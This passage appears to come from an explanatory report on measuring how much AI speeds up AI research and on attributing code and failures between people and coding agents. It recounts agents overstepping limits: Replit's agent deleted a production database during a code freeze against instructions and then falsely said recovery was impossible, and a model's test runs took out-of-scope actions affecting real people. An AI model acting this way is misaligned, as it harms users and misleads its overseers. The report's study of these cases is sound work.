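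With both inputs doubled, Greenblatt's formula gives

*2^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 1.46 × 1.37 ≈ 2*

Faster researchers alone would have raised the pace to 1.46 times its earlier level, and the extra compute brings it to 2 times. On a logarithmic scale, faster researchers contribute 55% of the doubling and compute contributes 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in those proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% due to everything else.

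This calculation infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes Tadepalli's caveat that extra research compute may become more expensive as a company adds more, because it must buy scarce chips or take capacity away from training and customers. Anthropic would then have added less compute, and AI's share would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

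The interviews offer some support for Tadepalli. One Anthropic researcher described now being limited by ideas and compute instead of code. This suggests that additional compute had become more useful, but it doesn't show how much more the company provided.

Anthropic's compute records could settle this. METR had planned to check how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. That split would not have isolated experiments anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how AI companies allocate compute, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee its actions. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require figures that separate experiments from training and cover the period before the acceleration.

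### Whether the extra compute is AI's effect

The 44% and 80% figures could both be correct if the first measures AI's direct effect and the second its total effect. Suppose the pace doubled only because researchers became twice as fast and Anthropic doubled its research compute in response. Without AI, neither change would have happened and the pace would have stayed at 1, so AI's total effect is the whole doubling. If Anthropic had adopted AI but kept its compute fixed, the pace would have risen to 1.46, and that rise is the direct effect. According to Barlark, Tadepalli charitably reads METR as having credited the extra compute to AI because that compute only became useful once AI had arrived.

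This reasoning applies only to the compute that Anthropic added because of AI's help with research. Anthropic might have bought some of the chips anyway. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which gave it money for chips however fast its researchers worked. If half of the extra research compute would have been bought anyway, AI's total share would be 44% plus half of 36%, or 62%. To find the actual share, an evaluator would need to know why Anthropic bought the chips as well as how many it bought.

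If the extra compute would have come anyway, we get the same double counting as with Ruth's ten features. Removing only the AI lowers the pace by 0.63, and removing only the extra compute lowers it by 0.54. These add up to 1.17, which is more than the whole gain of 1. Tadepalli's 55 to 45 split avoids this by using logarithms, but using logarithms is also only a convention.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. A government considering a cap on research compute needs to know how much progress would slow if companies kept their AI but could not add chips. Tadepalli favors restrictions of this kind. In the simple case, such a restriction would cut the pace from 2 to 1.46.

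For Anthropic's threshold, the total effect makes more sense than the direct effect. Suppose AI makes one company's researchers twice as fast but its compute stays fixed. Its pace rises to 1.46 times what it was, and AI gets all the credit. A second company has the same AI and doubles its research compute to match, so its pace doubles, but on the direct measure AI gets only 55% of the credit. The second company is improving its models faster, and its better models give it reason to buy still more compute. Yet its progress would look less AI-driven on the direct measure, and a company could lower AI's measured share by buying chips.

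Growth in compute also speeds up research, independently of AI's help. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up research about 1.6-fold annually. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI's own contribution would be a factor of two, but research would be running 5.1 times as fast. Testers would then have far less time with each new model, so a limit meant to protect that time would have to apply to the overall pace of research, regardless of how much AI contributed.

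### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Because attribution was uncertain, Anthropic had considerable freedom in how it described its position. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company judged the risk of catastrophe from models automating research to be very low. METR reviewed that section in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the danger of research speeding up substantially before AI could automate it fully.

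By August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed that statement to investors. Brinsa contrasts it with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

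The public statement accurately reported the central estimate, but that estimate was too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers who saw only "not yet" could not tell how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

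An outside review in August might have revealed this sooner. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request one, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment and its review of the August report appeared on November 5, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather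 than on what we have observed from current models".

### Counting expected progress

The main advantage of counting expected progress is that it shows acceleration sooner. METR's estimate rests on about a year of scores. If a company's pace climbed steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times its old rate over a year, the pace would reach 2 after six months, but the average for the year would reach 2 only at the end. A company that waited for the average would always recognize the speedup late while its research was accelerating. Anthropic's researchers also know which experiments are going well long before a finished model has a score.

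Anthropic could also acknowledge the threshold in November without first settling how much AI had contributed over the past year. It still had to expect that AI would "plausibly" cause the coming acceleration, but that is a low standard of proof. A low standard suits an early warning, because a company that had to prove AI's share could keep disputing the 44% and 80% figures while the pace of research rose.

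The drawback of relying on expectations is that outsiders can hardly check them. Anyone with the scores can recalculate a trend, but Anthropic redacted its forecasts. The company could declare the threshold met a few months earlier or later, and nobody outside could show that it had misjudged its own prospects. Even honest forecasts can be far off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt, whose formula both Kwa and Tadepalli use, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company with the same expectation would have had no early warning.

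Relying on expectations also let Anthropic leave open whether its July models had already crossed the threshold, so the November statement doesn't show whether the August one was right.

Anthropic could recover some of what it loses by giving dated forecasts to an outside evaluator. If it had recorded in August that it expected a pace of 1.9 to 2.3 by November, METR could have compared that range with the scores. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could keep such records, but the public would see the comparison only if Anthropic gave up the right to redact it.

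## Recording which work an agent did

A good record should be enough to show which lines of code an agent wrote, without the estimate of how long the work would have taken otherwise that is needed to measure how much agents speed it up. Most software firms track changes to their code in Git, a program that stores successive versions, but Git has no field for an AI agent.

### How Git records authorship

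Each Git commit has a field for the author, who wrote the change, and one for the committer, who last stored it in the repository's history. These differ when, for instance, Ruth writes a fix and Daniel applies it to another branch. Git copies both names from settings on the computer that makes the commit and does not check them, so an agent on Ruth's laptop will usually commit as Ruth.

Git's *git blame* command also shows which commit last changed each line of a file and who made that change. Whoever last changed a line may not have originally written it. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that the command also doesn't show whether the change came from a person, an AI or both.

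Labels at the end of commit messages, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude", partly fill this gap. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), an agent that discloses its involvement usually names itself as co-author and its user as the main author. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found projects that ask contributors to add "Co-Authored-By" or "Assisted-By" labels, mainly to help reviewers check AI-generated content. One project distinguishes between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written contributions.

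### How the record degrades

Suppose Ruth's agent has its own account, and the line history for the reminders starts out correct. Before the merge, Ruth renames a variable that appears in 30 of the agent's lines and moves another 40 lines to a different file. Daniel runs a formatter, a program that tidies code layout, and it re-indents 200 of the agent's other lines. Finally, Ruth uses a squash merge to combine all the commits into one under her own name.

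| Lines attributed after each step | Agent | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First commits | 380 | 20 | 0 |
| Ruth renames a variable | 350 | 50 | 0 |
| Ruth moves 40 lines | 310 | 90 | 0 |
| Daniel reformats 200 lines | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Ruth squashes the commits | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The agent wrote nearly all of this code, but the line history now attributes none of it to the agent. If Ruth keeps the agent's label on the combined commit, the label covers all 400 lines, including her own 20. If she has turned the label off, no record of the agent remains. *Will It Survive?* (2026) uses the term "agent-attributed code" because a label on a pull request does not show who wrote each line.

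Git has options that ignore changes in spacing and follow moved lines, so two people can calculate different shares from the same history. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a study that treated a line as ended after any later change, without stating how it handled renames, moves or spacing. If it counted all of these as changes, the 200 agent lines that Daniel's formatter changed would have counted as ended, even though they still do the same thing.

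### Voluntary labels

Labels that credit work to agents can rarely be checked, but the developers of one project know that agents wrote all its code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes the project, a computer-checked proof in quantum complexity theory that took 2,778 commits. Agent accounts made 464 of them, and another 324 named an agent as co-author, so the labels identify only 28.4% of the agents' commits. Early in the project, agents ran on the developers' computers and committed under the developers' names.

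Labels are also easy to miss. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. A search for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them; the rest were identifiable only from text in commit messages. Because squash merges had erased its name, OpenAI's Codex left just 843 identifiable commits, although another dataset lists 814,522 of its pull requests. That dataset lists only 5,137 pull requests by Claude Code, so counting pull requests instead of commits would reverse the two agents' ranking.

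Settings also affect the count, because users can replace Claude Code's label with any text and turn Cursor's off. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for evidence of agents in pull requests from branches named after a tool, and found it for 98% of Copilot's branches and 95% of Codex's, but only 49% of Cursor's and 42% of Claude's.

Labels can also overcount AI work. In 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits even when developers had not used Copilot, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Searching commit messages for the names of AI tools also produces false matches. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that only 31% of commits mentioning AI explicitly credited it with the work. Most of the others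 had messages such as "add Copilot support".

A missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. In *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) found that bot accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests in two large AI projects. They concluded that a roughly twentyfold rise in monthly pull requests was "overwhelmingly human-driven". But they suggested that AI may have generated many of the pull requests people submitted, and acknowledged that the repositories' data cannot show this.

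### Logs from the tool

A coding tool can log each edit as the agent makes it, whether or not anyone adds a label. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to publish them. The logging software compares the agent's edits with the final commit and marks each committed line as human or agent-written. Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines on average, but few sessions were close to that average. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and in 25% it wrote none.

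Logs also record work that leaves no trace in the repository. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced in these sessions ended up in commits. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that studies of committed code miss errors that someone caught and fixed before committing.

The sample covers early adopters with public repositories, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging software. If a developer discarded all of a session's output, the session's log never entered the dataset. Even with full logs, Baumann and colleagues could match only 47.7% of sessions unambiguously to committed lines, because one session can contribute to several commits and one commit can draw on several sessions.

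An employer can collect more complete data. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had Microsoft's usage logs and a list of every engineer who could have used the agents, so they could distinguish engineers who did not use the agents from those whose use left no public trace. But a tool's log does not record code that an engineer pastes in from another company's chatbot.

### Classifiers that guess from the code

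If nobody labeled or logged AI-written code, an organization can try to identify it with a classifier. Researchers often report a classifier's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI-written sample higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.96 for short Python functions. The human examples dated from 2018, and a model wrote the AI examples from descriptions of human-written functions.

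Agent work is much harder to identify in real commits. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, hid the labels on 2.7 million commits and tested whether classifiers could recover them. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.859. At the threshold the researchers chose, its precision was 0.332, so only about a third of the commits it flagged carried an agent label.

The precision is low largely because labeled agent commits are rare, at about 59 in every 1,000. Of those 59, the classifier flags about 29 and misses about 30. It also flags about 59 commits that are presumed human, for a total of about 88 flags. Some of these presumed human commits may be agent commits that never had a label, so the true precision could be higher.

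A firm that only wants a total can correct for these errors:

*agent share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

With 8.8% of commits flagged, a false-alarm rate of 6.3% and a detection rate of 49.7%, the formula gives a share of about 6%. If the false-alarm rate were 8%, the share would be only 2%.

Such errors are likely because the classifiers rely mainly on how a commit describes the change. Claude Code's typical message was 73 words long, while a typical human message was 10. A classifier that used only the message did as well as one that also used the code, while one that used only the code had an AUC of 0.716. People have also begun to write longer messages, which makes their commits harder to tell from agents' commits. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, their best classifier did little better than chance on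 its commits, with an AUC of 0.524.

### Formats that tie lines to conversations

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed format that links ranges of lines of code to the conversation that produced them. It can also record the model and mark each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To trace a line, an engineer finds the last commit that changed it in the line history, then looks up that commit's trace.

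The format helps mainly by giving access to the instructions, which an engineer repairing Ruth's reminders would need. It also helps with mixed work, though the label "mixed" does not show who contributed what. An example commit from Git AI, an open-source tool with a similar purpose, is 92% AI, 6% human and 2% mixed.

Reformatting can still break the lookup because it starts from the line history. After Daniel runs his formatter, the history leads to his commit instead of the agent's. Agent Trace can store a hash, a short code computed from the text, to find lines that have moved, but changing even one character normally changes the hash. The specification also leaves open where to store traces and how to handle merges.

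Firms would also need to keep the original conversations. A scientific software project working under nuclear quality rules linked its commits to AI-generated summaries of agent sessions, but *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that the summaries shortened or obscured what the agent had decided.

### Why the shares cannot be compared

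Suppose a team merges ten pull requests. An agent wrote one of them, with 4,000 lines in 20 commits. People wrote the other nine, with a total of 1,000 lines in 27 commits. The agent's share is 80% of lines, 43% of commits and 10% of pull requests. If the team squashes each pull request into one commit, the agent's share of commits also drops to 10%.

The published estimates differ in the same way:

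| Source | AI share | What the share is out of |
|---|---:|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 55.3% | Committed lines in sessions that developers chose to publish |
| Horikawa and colleagues | 10.8% | Claude Code and human commits in established repositories, August 2026 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | 6.7% | Non-bot commits in projects with some labeled AI work, March 2026 |
| METR | About 4% | GitHub commits, counting only Claude Code, early 2026 |
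| Li and colleagues | Under 0.2% | Merged pull requests in two projects, counting only bot accounts |

Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% are shares of code, so they aren't comparable to shares of commits. They are also hard to compare with each other, because one company might count a line when an engineer accepts a suggestion and the other when the line is merged. The companies might treat edited lines, tests and automatically generated files differently too. A change in one company's share over time is more informative, provided that its tools, label settings and counting rules stay the same.

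### When an agent acts under an employee's account

Agents also run commands, many of which never appear in a commit. Terminal commands made up more than 45% of agents' actions in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. If Ruth's agent uses her account to delete a database, the server will log the deletion under her name. The firm cannot easily separate her actions from the agent's or block the agent without locking her out. The agent can also do anything that her account allows.

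The quantum proof project shows how misleading such records can be. Agents wrote all 782 of the replies that developers' accounts posted to reviewers' comments on particular lines. Some safeguards also depended on labels that marked commits as automated. Automatic repairs stopped after five consecutive marked commits, but any unmarked commit reset the count. Another rule kept the automated reviewer from reacting to automated commits, but the draft of that rule recognized only Claude's markers, so Codex's commits could set off further rounds of review.

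Giving the agent its own account separates its actions from Ruth's and lets the firm revoke its access. But a log that names only the agent omits the person who asked for the work. Delegated permissions can record both. In OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access, the digital pass a program presents can identify the user and the program acting for her. The firm can also restrict the pass to a particular task. Even if Ruth can delete production data, an agent whose pass covers only the reminder code cannot. The chain of delegation can include more than one agent, since in 48% of the Claude Code sessions the agent handed work to another.

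A log is less useful if the agent or its user can rewrite it. In one kind of tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. They could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, so the firm must also store the latest hash where neither the agent nor its user can change it.

agentdiff, an open-source tool, signs its attribution records with a cryptographic key. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since signing, but not that the record was accurate or complete in the first place. If an agent can use the key on Ruth's laptop, it could sign a false record.

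Standards for recording agents' work are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on AI agents. Its cybersecurity center also published a concept paper on how organizations should identify agents, limit their authority, link their actions to human authorization and keep tamper-proof logs. The paper invites comments and imposes no requirements. Agent Trace, which covers code but not commands or permissions, came out in January as a draft for comment, version 0.1.0. In April, Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, saw only "early interest" in it.

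### The costs of keeping records

Session logs contain a lot of information about the people who direct agents. Baumann and colleagues could identify every pause longer than two minutes. They also had a language model classify users as "expert nitpickers", "vague requesters" or "mind changers". Their subjects had volunteered, but an employer could do the same to its staff. Engineers who expect this may switch to tools the firm does not log, which would make its records less complete. A firm could reduce the risk by letting people open the conversations only when investigating a failure.

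Records of agents' work can be large but still cheap to store. The quantum proof project recorded about 30 billion tokens, or 238,000 for each line of finished code. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 120 gigabytes. Most of it was material that the agents read repeatedly, and they wrote only about 680 tokens per line themselves. Finding the relevant exchange in these records may be harder than storing them.

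Stigma gives people a reason not to disclose AI use. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who, after VS Code's false labels appeared, worried about seeming to use an AI tool that an employer had not approved and wrote that "this could cost people their jobs". Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer who rejected a pull request that added 8,770 lines because they thought it was probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines of code, and the unlabeled commits could not show who was right. If maintainers reject labeled work more readily, contributors will stop labeling it, and the remaining labels will come mostly from people who risk little by disclosing.

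### Whether labels matter if the standard is the same

Labeling code that an agent wrote can help reviewers use their limited time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognize machine-generated code, but checked it more and repaired it better when researchers told them it was machine-generated. Some developers may object that labels are pointless if all code must pass the same tests and review. This is a good argument against rejecting code merely because an agent wrote it, but not against labeling it.

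Labeling changes as agent-written will probably become less helpful to reviewers as agents write more of the code. If 95 of every 100 changes carry the label, it no longer helps a reviewer decide which ones to read closely. A record of the model and instructions behind each change would still be useful, for example to find other code by a model that repeatedly makes the same mistake.

Independent review also depends on knowing who directed the work. The nuclear rules require someone other than the originator to verify a change. If the record names only an agent, Ruth could approve work she had requested herself.

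### What a perfect record would leave out

Even if Ruth's firm had logged every line, instruction and command, it still would not know whether the outage would have happened if she had written the code by hand, because the log would show only what happened with the agent.

The record also wouldn't determine who should answer for the outage. The nuclear software project treats the person directing the work as its author, no matter how much of the code an agent wrote. Ruth's firm could adopt that rule, or it could make Daniel answer for whatever he approves.

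## Finding the cause of an error when people and agents share the work

If Ruth's firm has kept good records, the engineers on call can trace the Monday outage to her reminder feature within minutes. To find out what was wrong with the feature, they can load three million log entries into a copy of the system and rerun the reminders, changing one condition at a time.

Each rerun is a but-for test, which removes one condition to see whether the failure still happens. The agent's code and Ruth's schedule are both but-for causes, because removing either prevents the outage.

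### Why "root cause" misleads

Many investigations end by naming a root cause, the one underlying condition that is supposed to explain the rest. The reminder outage has several candidates, and it would not have happened if any of them had been missing. Besides the code and the schedule, the tests used a log of only twenty entries, Daniel approved the change, and no alarm went off as the rounds grew slower.

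The error had several real causes, and the question an investigator asks determines which one gets blamed as the root cause. Asking why each round took so long leads to the agent's code. Asking why the rounds came so close together leads to Ruth, and asking why nobody noticed leads to the tests or to Daniel.

A list of the conditions that led to the error, and the effort needed to remove each, is more useful than a single cause. The engineers might rewrite the search in an hour and add an alarm in ten minutes without deciding which omission was the real cause.

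### Ten faults from a thousand changes

The same problem appears when a firm looks at many changes together. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, 50 of them are faulty, and review catches 80% of the faults:

*faults reaching users = changes × fault rate × miss rate = 1,000 × 5% × 20% = 10*

| Fault rate | Miss rate | Faults reaching users |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 20% | 10 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
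| 2.5% | 10% | 2.5 |

Halving the agents' fault rate would prevent five of the ten failures, and so would halving the reviewers' miss rate. Flawless agents would prevent all ten, as would flawless review. Each failure required both an agent's fault and a reviewer's miss, so the firm can't attribute it to either side alone. If the firm attributed to each side every failure that side could have prevented, it would count 20 failures instead of ten.

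The firm can still decide what to do. If writing clearer tickets would take 100 hours and halve the fault rate, while halving the miss rate would take 250 more hours of reviewing, the firm should start with the tickets. It should then recalculate, because there would be fewer faults to find and the extra reviewing would prevent only 2.5 failures instead of five.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch the same share of faults no matter which faults the agents stop making. If the 25 faults a better agent avoids are all obvious ones that reviewers would have caught anyway, ten faults still reach users.

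Comparing agents' code with handwritten code raises the same difficulty. Suppose people would have made 30 faulty changes, and reviewers would have missed only 10% of them because the writer could explain the code. Three faults would have reached users, so switching to agents caused seven more. If the firm counts the higher fault rate first, it attributes two of the seven to that rate and five to weaker review. If it counts weaker review first, it attributes three to review and four to the higher fault rate. The total is seven in either order, and that total is what matters for deciding whether to use agents.

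### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to grade causes. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

*1 ÷ (1 + k)*

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

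The agent's code, Ruth's schedule and Daniel's approval each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing any one of them would have prevented the outage. The degrees can add up to more than 1 because they are not shares. Requiring a second reviewer's approval would not reduce Daniel's responsibility, because each reviewer could have stopped the change alone.

The measure also handles failures with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a runaway backup had also overloaded the database that morning and would have stalled it by itself. Under the but-for test, neither the reminders nor the backup counts as a cause, because the other would still have stalled the database. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of 1/2. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this approach to causation with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts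 a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both are causes under that test too.

The formula depends only on the shortest route to a different outcome, which *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes. Suppose a release stops only if Daniel and at least one of two junior engineers object, and nobody objects. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though stopping the release required Daniel's objection but only one of the juniors'. A Shapley value would give Daniel two thirds of the responsibility and each junior a sixth. That ranks the three people better, but it measures their responsibility only relative to one another, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degree to be comparable across failures.

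Neither measure depends on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately. A person's degree of blame is their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman whose bullet kills the prisoner has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

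Suppose Daniel, based on what he had read, would have estimated a 5% chance that his approval would lead to an outage. His degree of blame is 0.05. Suppose Ruth had seen the log grow by 100,000 entries on the first day, knew that every round read all of it, and would have estimated a 60% chance of trouble. Her degree of blame for leaving the schedule alone is 0.6. They were equally responsible, but a manager has much more reason to reprimand Ruth.

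A reviewer could exploit this measure by reading nothing and therefore knowing nothing. A firm that wants careful review should instead base the measure on the chance that a careful reader would have seen. The measure is harder to apply to an agent, because investigators would first have to establish what information had influenced its actions.

### Asking a model where a run went wrong

Some systems divide a task among several agents, for example one that plans, one that searches the web and one that writes code. When the result is wrong, an engineer may have to read the agents' entire exchange to find the mistake. Researchers have tried using a language model to find it instead.

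Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems that had tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts labeled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step. A step counts as decisive if correcting it, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours labeling, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

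A failure can have more than one decisive step, so Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest. This rule identifies a single step for every failure, but it can blame a step only because it came first. Under this rule, the Monday outage would be the agent's fault, because the agent wrote the code before Ruth changed the schedule.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with several procedures. It named the agent most accurately, 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once. Judging the steps one by one worked best for finding the step, but accuracy was only 14.2%. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

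Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on part of the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
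| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Models have improved a great deal, but Opus 5 still picks the wrong step in about half of the short logs and nearly two thirds of the long ones. Small differences between the newer models mean little. The long-log results are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the researchers tested 28 long logs. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 at finding the step in long logs, 39% to 36%, is a difference of one log.

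Part of the remaining difficulty may be that models don't fully use information they already have. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models as they read the logs. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of asking the model directly.

Specialized methods do somewhat better than plain questions. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy for agents and 50.0% for steps after filtering irrelevant detail out of the logs. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% and 63.9%, but it used Who&When only as a secondary test, so its main scores can't be compared with those in the table.

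Models can most easily score well at finding the cause of an error when the fewest people or agents contributed to it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out single-agent runs because models already correctly identify the cause of nearly all failures in them. It also kept only runs that contained a single error, which would have excluded Ruth's outage.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that other researchers consider labeling a single step as the error ill-posed in many cases, and adds that the position of the label can distort scores. If 40% of the labeled errors were in step two, a program that always answered "step two" would score 40% without reading anything. The paper therefore reports how much better a method does than a guess based on position. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and has models list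 several steps that contributed to a failure, with a reason and a better action for each. An engineer could use this list much like the list of conditions behind the outage.

Unreliable verdicts can still be useful in aggregate. All of Zhang and colleagues' procedures correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often in one hand-built system. A firm could learn from a hundred failures which agent to improve first, even though it would have little reason to trust the verdict on any one of them.

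### Why a replay may not reproduce the error

The reminder code fails every time the engineers load the log and start the rounds, but an agent is less predictable. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different plan. Between runs, a website's text may also change, or the supplier may update the model. If an agent deleted a database, someone must restore the data before the error can be reproduced.

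Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows how much repeated runs can vary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one security exercise 43 times with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In nine runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, an investigator who reran the exercise five times would see no such action about 31% of the time. Even without a fix, ten runs in a row would be clean about 10% of the time, so ten clean runs would be weak evidence that a fix had worked.

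Investigators can instead restart a run many times from the same point, with and without one change, and compare how often it fails. This estimates the probability of failure but does not reconstruct the original event. If correcting one step cuts the failure rate from 80% to 30%, the step clearly mattered, but Who&When's definition doesn't cover this result because it assumes that a correction either fixes the run or doesn't.

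### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a coding platform with its own agent. The agent deleted the data in his production database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing.

The agent's explanations were poor evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin asked the agent why this had happened, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model can generate a plausible story from the conversation alone, so the answer doesn't establish what led to the deletion. The agent also stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced by LatestLY. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), still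 refers to permanent data loss.

Lemkin wrote that Replit "went rogue", which puts the cause in the agent's conduct. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible", which puts the cause in the product's design. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. The production data would have survived if the databases had already been separate or if the agent had respected the freeze.

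Masad promised the customer, Lemkin, a refund before knowing the cause of the error. In the same post, quoted by NDTV, he promised a postmortem, a review held after a failure, "to determine exactly what happened".

### Amazon and the Kiro agent

The two sides in the Kiro case disagree on substance. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarizes the *Financial Times* account, which relied on four unnamed people. They described a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". One called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

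Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions, not the agent, and The Decoder reports that it also called AI's involvement "a coincidence". The company replied that the interruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It said no customer had contacted the company about it.

AI could have made the outage more likely even if, as Amazon argued, the same mistake could happen without it. Suppose an engineer with those permissions would delete the environment in one of every 1,000 such repairs, and the agent would do so in 20 of every 1,000. Neither could delete it without the permissions, but the agent would still make an outage 20 times as likely. AI's involvement would be a coincidence only if the two rates were about the same. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates in its reply.

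The accounts also conflict over whether there was another outage. In its reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". According to The Decoder, the company had said that a second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which is a narrower denial.

### Anthropic's security tests

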